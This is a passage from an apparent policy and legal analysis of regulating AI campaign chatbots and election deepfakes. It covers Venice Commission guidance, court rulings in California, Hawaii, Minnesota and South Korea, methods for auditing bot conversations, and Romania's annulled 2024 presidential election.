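The lack of synchronicity also makes false claims harder to correct, even though a private conversation reaches fewer people than a broadcast. A rival or a journalist can answer a false advertisement seen by millions the same evening, but when a bot makes a false claim to one voter, nobody else knows there is anything to answer.

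The Court's reasoning about money, however, weighs against banning bots that persuade voters. The Court accepted special rules for television partly because advertisers paid sums far beyond the reach of most campaign groups. Conversations with a bot cost far less, so a ban would do little to protect poor groups from rich ones and could take away one of the few campaign tools both can afford.

The judgment would probably help a state defend a narrow ban on some AI conversations, if its parliament had studied the evidence first. It gives much weaker support to a general ban on persuasion bots. The Venice Commission advises states to consider how broadcast and online media differ in influence, which is another reason not to copy television rules in full.

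### Banning automated and microtargeted advertising

In paragraph 11 of the Declaration, the Venice Commission suggests that states could ban some paid political advertising on social media during election periods, particularly when it uses "automated mass dissemination" or AI-based microtargeting. Such a ban would cover only paid advertising in one kind of medium, as did the British television ban, which was upheld for that reason. Unlike the British ban, it would apply only during election periods.

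The phrase "automated mass dissemination" would be hard to turn into a clear law. Software distributes nearly all advertising on social media, so the phrase could cover every political advertisement there. A legislator who meant only networks of automated accounts would have to specify that in the law.

The persuasion evidence hardly supports a ban on microtargeting, since tailoring arguments to the individual added little in the *Science* experiments. Better reasons for restricting microtargeting are the misuse of personal data and the risk that a campaign will make contradictory promises to different voters. The EU's consent rules and its ban on political profiling already partly address these problems. The case against mass dissemination is stronger, because online messages differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness. But a spending limit would address the advantage of paid reach without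 banning any message.

A ban could also make campaigns harder to observe. It would not cover texts or unpaid bots, so campaigns would have a reason to move from advertisements, which a public repository can record, to private conversations, which it mostly can't. Google and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising in the EU already pushes campaigns towards private conversations. Labels, the repository and spending limits should be properly tested before a state introduces a ban. A European court might still uphold a ban, but an American court almost certainly wouldn't.

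### A quiet period before the vote

There is better evidence for banning unsolicited AI messages just before polling day. Persuasion fades over weeks, so a conversation the evening before should still have nearly its full effect when the person votes. A rival also has no time to reply to a false claim made that evening. However, no experiment has measured the effect of contact on the eve of a real vote, and the ban would not protect people who vote by post weeks earlier.

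A ban would also stop useful messages. A candidate falsely accused on the final weekend needs to reach voters quickly, and reminders of when the polls close help all voters. General Comment 34 suggests that such a ban should be short and specific. In it, the Human Rights Committee expressed concern about bans on door-to-door canvassing but accepted that states may restrict opinion polls just before a vote.

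A defensible ban on AI campaigning before an election would last a day or two and cover only conversations that the system starts, so voters could still ask a campaign's bot questions. France's rule for the day before the vote is simpler because it makes no distinction between human and automated messages. A state that bans only automated messages has to explain why voters need protection from a bot but not from a volunteer who pastes in the same text. The best explanation is scale, since a bot can start a million conversations on the last evening.

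In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that Alabama could not punish a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial. In 1992 it allowed a campaign-free zone around polling places. An exemption for neutral voting reminders is sensible, but it would make an American rule depend on content and so expose it to strict scrutiny.

A consent rule would be easier to defend in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court left in place a federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones without consent, which political consultants had challenged, although courts now interpret that law as not covering most texts to a chosen list of voters. A consent rule would restrict campaigns for longer than a two-day silence, but it is milder in that each voter decides whether to hear from the bot, rather than the state deciding for everyone.

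### Limits on length and speed

A limit on how much or how fast a bot may write has the most direct experimental support. In the contest with debaters, holding the AI to roughly human length and speed eliminated its lead. The rule would also be clear, because anyone can measure word counts and writing speed.

Its aim is much harder to justify. The limits worked largely by making the AI give fewer checkable claims. Most of a typical model's claims are accurate, so the rule would keep more true statements from voters than false ones. It would also do little about texting campaigns, whose messages are already short, or about a bot's ability to hold thousands of conversations at once.

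Supporters could compare the limit to a rule against loudspeaker vans, which restricts volume but not content. But a loudspeaker disturbs people who never agreed to listen, while someone reading a long message can stop. A South Korean decision on message format also suggests that courts may be sceptical. In April 2026 the country's Constitutional Court ruled seven to two against a ban on multimedia campaign messages in elections for the heads of cooperatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules Ban on Multimedia Messages in Cooperative Leader Election Campaigns*.

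The main difficulty is that nobody can check dozens of claims during a chat. A milder rule could address this by requiring the bot to give a source when the voter asks for one and to let the voter keep a copy of the conversation. A duty to correct false claims would address inaccuracy directly, whereas a length limit reduces false claims only by reducing how much the bot can say.

### Deepfake bans and the courts

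The Venice Commission is firmer about deepfakes, which it says states should prohibit and punish. Paragraph 8 defines them as deceptive AI-generated content distributed to influence an election or to infringe voters' freedom to make informed decisions. The definition does not mention pictures or sound, so it could cover a texting bot that invents a rival's fraud conviction. The Commission is more cautious in the explanatory report, where it accepts that rules on removing false information would in principle appear justified but suggests that monitoring how messages spread may be safer than regulating their content.

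California shows how such a ban can fail. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, that mocked Kamala Harris's presidential campaign with an AI imitation of her voice. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two laws in September. AB 2839 restricted "materially deceptive" audio and video about candidates and elections, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such material after complaints.

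In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the United States District Court, E.D. California, struck down California's AB 2839. He accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that the state had a compelling interest in addressing them. The state's examples included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated Joe Biden and told people not to vote. But the law covered deepfakes that could harm a candidate and not flattering ones, so it discriminated by viewpoint. It also let anyone who received the material sue, whether or not it had harmed them. It exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, which the judge thought would undermine the humor.

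Mendez also listed narrower rules that might survive. California could punish false statements about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could allow only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. A ban on false voting instructions is the most useful of these for regulating campaign bots, because it would cover text, voice and video alike, and courts would not have to decide what counts as a deepfake.

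His reliance on counter-speech is less convincing for bots. He cited evidence that crowdsourced fact-checks on social media can expand to match the problem, but people can add them only to claims they can see, not to those a bot makes in a private text conversation. A state defending a rule on bots would therefore have a better answer than California did to the argument that more speech is enough.

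AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025) explains that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez ruled against it in early August 2025. California appealed in September 2025, and Kohls's lawyers still listed his case as open in August 2026. Advocacy groups have joined both sides of the dispute over AB 2839. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California in the district court, and FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling against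 the law.

A federal judge struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law on 30 January 2026. The law banned reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or "changing the voting behavior of voters", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls the law overly broad. All campaigning aims to change how people vote, so only the deception can justify such a law.

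Minnesota's 2023 ban on deepfakes in the 90 days before an election remains in force, but no court has yet upheld it against a free-speech challenge. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban because a legislator had waited 16 months to challenge it (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). In a separate challenge by X, Elon Musk's social media company, a judge refused to give the company an early ruling in December 2025 because it had not shown that the law could harm it (summarised in Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*).

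### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has one of the strictest rules. Its parliament amended the election law in December 2023 to ban making or sharing realistic AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Outside the 90 days, such material is allowed if it is labelled. The ban does not cover typed conversation, but it probably would cover an AI agent that phoned voters in a realistic human voice, even if the agent disclosed that it was a machine.

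South Korean lawmakers first leaned towards allowing deepfakes with labels and discussed how AI could cut campaign costs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that they changed their minds after one member argued that fake videos were too hard to define and too easy to abuse. A blanket ban avoids arguments over what is deceptive, and the European court accepted the British television ban for a similar reason. But a blanket ban also prohibits a harmless, cartoonish advertisement if it looks real enough.

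The ban has not stopped people from posting the material. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, the election commission had asked for 8,832 posts to be deleted. Only 35 cases had led to a warning, a request for investigation or a criminal complaint. Officials told the newspaper that they struggle to find content in closed group chats and that people complain when they remove posts made by fans. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) describes the group's October 2025 challenge to the law. The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

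### The case for light regulation

The best argument against bans is that they restrict voters' right to receive information, which both treaties protect along with the right to give it. Voters who talk to a bot get answers to their own questions at a time that suits them, and much of what persuades them is factual. A state that bans these conversations because they are persuasive has decided that citizens shouldn't hear a case that might change their minds.

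AI also lets people campaign who could not do so before. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, points out that it lowers barriers to making content but also raises the risk of misinformation. A candidate with no staff can use it to answer voters in several languages and reply to an attack the same day. A ban hurts such a candidate much more than it hurts a party with a press office and a television budget.

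The third concern is who writes and applies the rules. Newsom objected to a video mocking a leader of his own party before he signed laws against videos like it. In the British case, the animal welfare group complained that the courts had deferred to a parliament of established parties, which benefited from the ban because they had free broadcasts. Even honest officials will make mistakes when they have to judge thousands of posts in a few weeks. A satirist who wins in court a year after the election has still lost the chance to speak before the vote.

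### Replies

Voters' right to receive information does not entitle campaigns to mislead them about who is speaking or when the polls close. The most persuasive AI systems tend to make many false claims, so longer conversations may harm voters as well as help them. This supports duties to correct errors and give sources, but advocates of light regulation are right that it doesn't support a general ban on persuasion.

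The argument about small campaigns applies to conversations but much less to reach, which a rich campaign can still buy. A state can also use thresholds to exempt the smallest campaigns. A short quiet period is a small burden on them, and it protects a candidate who has no staff to answer a flood of messages on the last night of the campaign.

The danger from incumbents is the most serious of the three objections, and good intentions do not remove it. The British government argued, citing the United States, that leaving the field unregulated also favours established politicians, but that does not make every regulation safe. The safeguards in paragraph 22 of the Declaration help if the appeal is quick enough to matter before the vote. The wording of the offence matters at least as much. Officials have far more room to play favourites when they must decide whether a joke harmed a candidate's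 prospects than when they only have to check whether a bot gave the wrong polling date or texted people during a quiet period.

A fair rule on fakes would also cover those that flatter a candidate. In February 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, a candidate for district mayor in the Korean city of Ulsan posted an AI-made news report in which *TIME* magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. The election commission reported him to the police, and he withdrew two weeks later. California's law, which targeted fakes likely to harm a candidate, was not written to address flattering ones.

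## Supervision, evidence and remedies

Officials can easily judge an offence such as giving voters the wrong polling date, but only once they know about it. Conversations between a campaign's AI and voters are private, so a regulator needs a way to see them, a legal power to demand records, and enough staff to act before the vote. The best-known projects of late 2026 dealt with invoices and public posts, and the US federal regulator could not penalise anyone.

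### What an enforcer needs

The Venice Commission wants an independent body to enforce the rules in the 2024 Declaration (paragraph 13). The body should have adequate resources and powers and be able to act quickly (paragraph 52). The Commission also says that an impartial authority should be able to order private companies to remove "clearly defined content", and that criminal penalties may suit the most serious cases. Anyone the body punishes must be able to appeal (paragraph 22).

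The Commission did not mention a power to obtain evidence. In paragraph 19 it asks states to ensure that private companies cooperate with governments, but a vendor whose bot has misled voters may not want to. An enforcer should be able to order the campaign and its vendor to hand over the bot's instructions, the list of people it contacted and the conversations, and to delete nothing in the meantime. The records that vendors must keep under the EU Political Advertising Regulation mostly concern the money and the sponsor, not what the bot wrote. If the vendor is abroad, the enforcer also needs help from a regulator there, and the Commission asks for closer cooperation across borders.

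Speed is harder to achieve. Under the Code, people have three to five days to lodge an electoral complaint, and the first body to hear it has another three to five days to decide. If a bot starts telling voters on the Thursday before a Sunday election that a candidate has withdrawn, the decision could come after the count. The enforcer therefore needs the power to suspend the bot the same day. A judge should review the order within another day, because a campaign wrongly silenced on the last weekend cannot make up the lost time before the vote.

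The texts are already on voters' phones, so an order to remove them would achieve little, and the enforcer should order a correction. The Commission holds that restrictions should generally target specific content, so the enforcer should stop the one bot without affecting the vendor's other clients.

### Conversations without a public copy

Only the voter and the vendor, which works for the campaign, have copies of a text conversation. Because every conversation is different, a transcript that contains a false claim proves only that the bot made the claim once, and the campaign can call it a glitch.

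Vendors could also alter their records, but regulators can detect this at little cost. At the end of each day, the vendor runs a program that reduces that day's logs to a short string of characters, called a hash, and sends only the hash to the regulator. If anyone later changes a word in the logs, the program will produce a different hash. The regulator learns nothing about any voter until it has grounds to demand the logs, and it can then check them against the hash. This method can't detect conversations that a vendor left out of the logs from the start, and it doesn't help with supporters who keep no logs.

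### Four ways to see what a bot wrote

| Method | Finds | Tends to miss | What officials learn about voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained transcripts | Any claim to any voter | Bots that keep no logs | Everything they wrote, without safeguards |
| Random samples read by auditors | Frequent faults | Rare faults | What a few hundred people wrote |
| Test accounts | Contradictory promises, missing labels | Bots that text only chosen voters | Nothing |
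| Voter complaints | Wrong dates, texts after an opt-out | Plausible falsehoods | What the complainant sends |

Transcripts are the best evidence, but they also pose the greatest danger to voters, because a government that could read what people told the opposition's chatbot could identify its opponents. The Venice Commission links privacy in elections to the secrecy of the ballot.

One solution is for the vendor to keep the bot's messages in readable form and encrypt the voters' messages, with a court holding the key. Officials could then search everything the bot wrote for a rival's name next to the word "convicted" without reading what voters wrote. Bots repeat what people tell them ("I'm sorry to hear about your husband's operation"), so software would have to remove such details from the bot's messages before officials search them.

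The European Data Protection Board says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that collecting less personal data may help large platforms reduce the risks they pose to society. A regulator that wants logs of political conversations should apply the same principle to itself. Voters' messages should still be deleted early, but the bot's messages, which reveal much less, could be kept for the years a slow investigation takes.

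Sampling exposes fewer people, but it is less likely to catch rare faults. The Wisconsin texting bot held 21,316 conversations by its vendor's count. If it made a particular false claim in one conversation out of 100, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it made the claim in one out of 1,000, about 21 voters would have received it, and the same sample would have only a 26% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 conversations. At three minutes each, an auditor could read 300 in two working days but would need about a month for 3,000. Sampling therefore suits a regulator who wants to know whether a bot often misleads people. The regulator has to draw the sample, since a vendor would be tempted to choose flattering conversations.

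Officials can use test accounts for invented voters, which intrudes on nobody's privacy. The Dutch data protection authority and ITS Rio used similar methods on general assistants, which answer anyone who asks. An official could pose as a tenant and then as a landlord, and compare the promises each receives from a campaign's bot. But a texting bot contacts people on a list, and an invented tenant isn't on it. If the law required vendors to provide a special number for testing, vendors could make the bot behave better on that number. Using real voters who volunteer to share their messages would avoid both problems, though there may not be many of them.

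Complaints are the cheapest source of evidence, and they let voters decide what to disclose. They work for faults that people notice, but they would not reveal most false claims, because participants in the experiments were poor at spotting them. Complaints can also mislead, since an opponent could manipulate a bot into saying something terrible and submit only the last message.

The least intrusive approach is to start with complaints and test accounts. If a voter complains and consents, the regulator can get the vendor's copy of that one conversation and see what led up to the complaint. If several complaints match, the regulator can search the bot's messages and then read a sample. A court should have to approve any access to the messages of voters who haven't consented.

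### What regulators could do in late 2026

Election authorities have mostly looked to AI for help with political finance accounts. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Political Finance Oversight* (Power and Jeong, 2026), a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, draws on interviews with nine authorities and three years of meetings. In the UK, researchers explored software that reads invoices and flags possible breaches. Lithuania uses algorithms to streamline financial reports and detect duplicates, and Mexico uses AI to track campaign expenses in near real time and audit suppliers. A lack of resources, digital skills and trust was the main barrier to wider use.

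These tools could free staff for harder work, and Mexico's checks on suppliers might lead an official to a texting vendor. But they track money and do not record what a bot told voters.

The UK Electoral Commission is developing a system to warn candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearance on social media. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) describes a pilot during the May 2026 local elections, in which an AI system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147 for staff to review. Staff found ten seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, chose three hours because that is roughly how long a post takes to go viral. He described the approach as "perpetrator neutral" because it does not depend on finding the culprit,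 which usually takes weeks or months.

The pilot suggests that a small team can handle the alerts, because staff had to look at only about one post in 20,000. It doesn't show how many deepfakes the software missed. The software also works only on posts it can read, so it couldn't detect a bot that sends the same lie by text message. Rangarajan doubted that his organisation was the right place for large-scale monitoring of social media.

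In the United States, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four of its six members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that it has lacked that number since spring 2025, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat. A third Republican later left, and only two Democrats remained. The FEC still published spending reports and flagged missing data, but more than 300 enforcement matters piled up. About a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

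The gap covered most of the 2026 midterm campaign. In July two House members, one from each party, asked the FEC for help with AI chatbots, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center's complaint about super PACs backed by AI investors also arrived while the FEC could not act on it.

The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a package of more than 100 appointments. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee had advanced them on party lines. Confirming them would restore the quorum but would not make the FEC an effective regulator. Enforcement takes four votes, so a commission of two Democrats and two Republicans could act only when all four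 agreed. The FEC has also lost many experienced staff.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, and guidelines from 2024 explain how. On 10 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft update and invited comments until 23 November. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* mentions generative AI, safer recommendation systems and better protection for candidates, but not chatbots. The guidelines cover a general assistant only if the Commission has designated it, or a service that contains it, as a very large platform or search engine. A company that texts voters for campaigns is neither, so even a good update would leave the conversations of a vendor like Convos to national authorities.

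### Romania cancels an election

If a regulator fails to stop a breach before the vote, the last remedy is to cancel the result. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 after videos promoting him spread widely on TikTok.

The Venice Commission's urgent report describes what followed. On 27 November two candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, alleging illegal campaign finance and deception of voters. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, intelligence reports on the campaign became public after the authorities declassified them. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the first round on its own initiative.

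The court found that voters had been the target of manipulation and that the candidates had not had equal opportunities. It blamed the campaign's use of digital technologies and AI, which was not transparent and breached electoral law, and money from undeclared sources, including online. It ordered the whole election to be rerun and kept the incumbent president in office until a successor took over.

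The president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly then asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The Commission replied on 27 January 2025 without judging the Romanian decision. Its main conditions were:

- Annulment is a last resort, and only for irregularities that may have affected the outcome.
- A court may act on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances, which the law must clearly regulate.
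- The candidates and parties affected can submit their views and evidence.
- The court states precisely which violations it found and on what evidence, and does not rely solely on classified intelligence.
- A court should in principle annul the result only in the areas affected.

The Romanian court's decision fits some of these conditions poorly. The court relied on a broad constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections, and the Commission pointed out that the court had not mentioned a more detailed law, which covers annulment at a competitor's request. The court used declassified information, but a candidate can't easily test an intelligence service's account even after it is published.

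The Commission also found it hard to see how a candidate's messages could justify annulment, since political claims usually fall under freedom of expression. Serious breaches of the rules on finance and disclosure can justify it, and so can interference by third parties or foreign states. A candidate who does very well online has not necessarily broken any rule. By this reasoning, a lawful and openly funded bot would not give grounds for annulment even if it changed a million votes, but secret funding might.

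Romania repeated the election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan won. In most of the countries the Venice Commission surveyed in 2009, a candidate whose breach led to an annulment could stand again.

### Proving that AI persuasion changed a result

A court needs "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It does not need proof that the result would have been different, which the Venice Commission considers too high a hurdle. National tests vary in strictness. In Norway and Romania, the irregularities must be more likely than not to have affected the result, while in Estonia and Mexico it is enough that they may have. Whoever challenges the result normally has to make the case, but a court that acts on its own initiative must justify its decision.

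If officials lose 300 ballots in a race decided by 200 votes, the result is obviously in doubt. But nobody can count how many voters a bot persuaded, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking how people voted after talking to it. A court would have to estimate the effect from the number of conversations and experimental evidence of how persuasive they are.

Suppose a candidate wins a council seat by 40 votes, and a bot with undeclared funding held 1,500 conversations on her behalf. If one person in 25 switched to her from her rival, as in the American experiment, she gained 60 votes and he lost 60, which added 120 to her margin and decided the election. If one in 100 switched, her margin grew by only 30 and she would have won anyway. A court that asks whether the bot may have affected the outcome could annul the result, but one that requires a probable effect could not.

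In a national election, the number of conversations a chatbot would need to change the result soon becomes implausible. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, who missed the run-off. If those extra votes would otherwise have gone to a range of candidates, a chatbot that converted one person in 25 would have needed almost nine million conversations to produce that lead, and only about 9.4 million Romanians voted. A texting bot almost certainly can't reach that many people, although social media can.

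The court would also have to decide how much of the bot's effect the breach caused. If the only breach was a missing AI label or a false claim, it may have caused almost none, because neither labels nor false claims made much difference to persuasion in the experiments. But if the bot could not have run without illegal secret funding, the court can reasonably count every vote the bot changed.

The vendor may hold better evidence of its bot's effect than any published experiment provides. Campaigns that test their messages often leave a random part of their list uncontacted. In the United States, public records show who voted, so an expert could measure the bot's effect on turnout by comparing the two groups. To learn whether the bot changed people's choice of candidate, someone would have to survey both groups soon after the vote. A court could order the vendor to hand over its lists, but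 it can't create a random comparison group after the election if the campaign didn't set one aside.

It is much easier to prove that a bot kept people from voting. If it gave 2,000 people the wrong date, officials could identify them from the logs and, in countries that record who voted, count how many did not vote. Under a 2022 amendment, Norway's parliament can decide by a two-thirds majority to order a new election if an extraordinary event has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. The Venice Commission includes cyber-attacks and disinformation campaigns among such events, and suggests that constitutional courts could have similar powers if they act on clear evidence.
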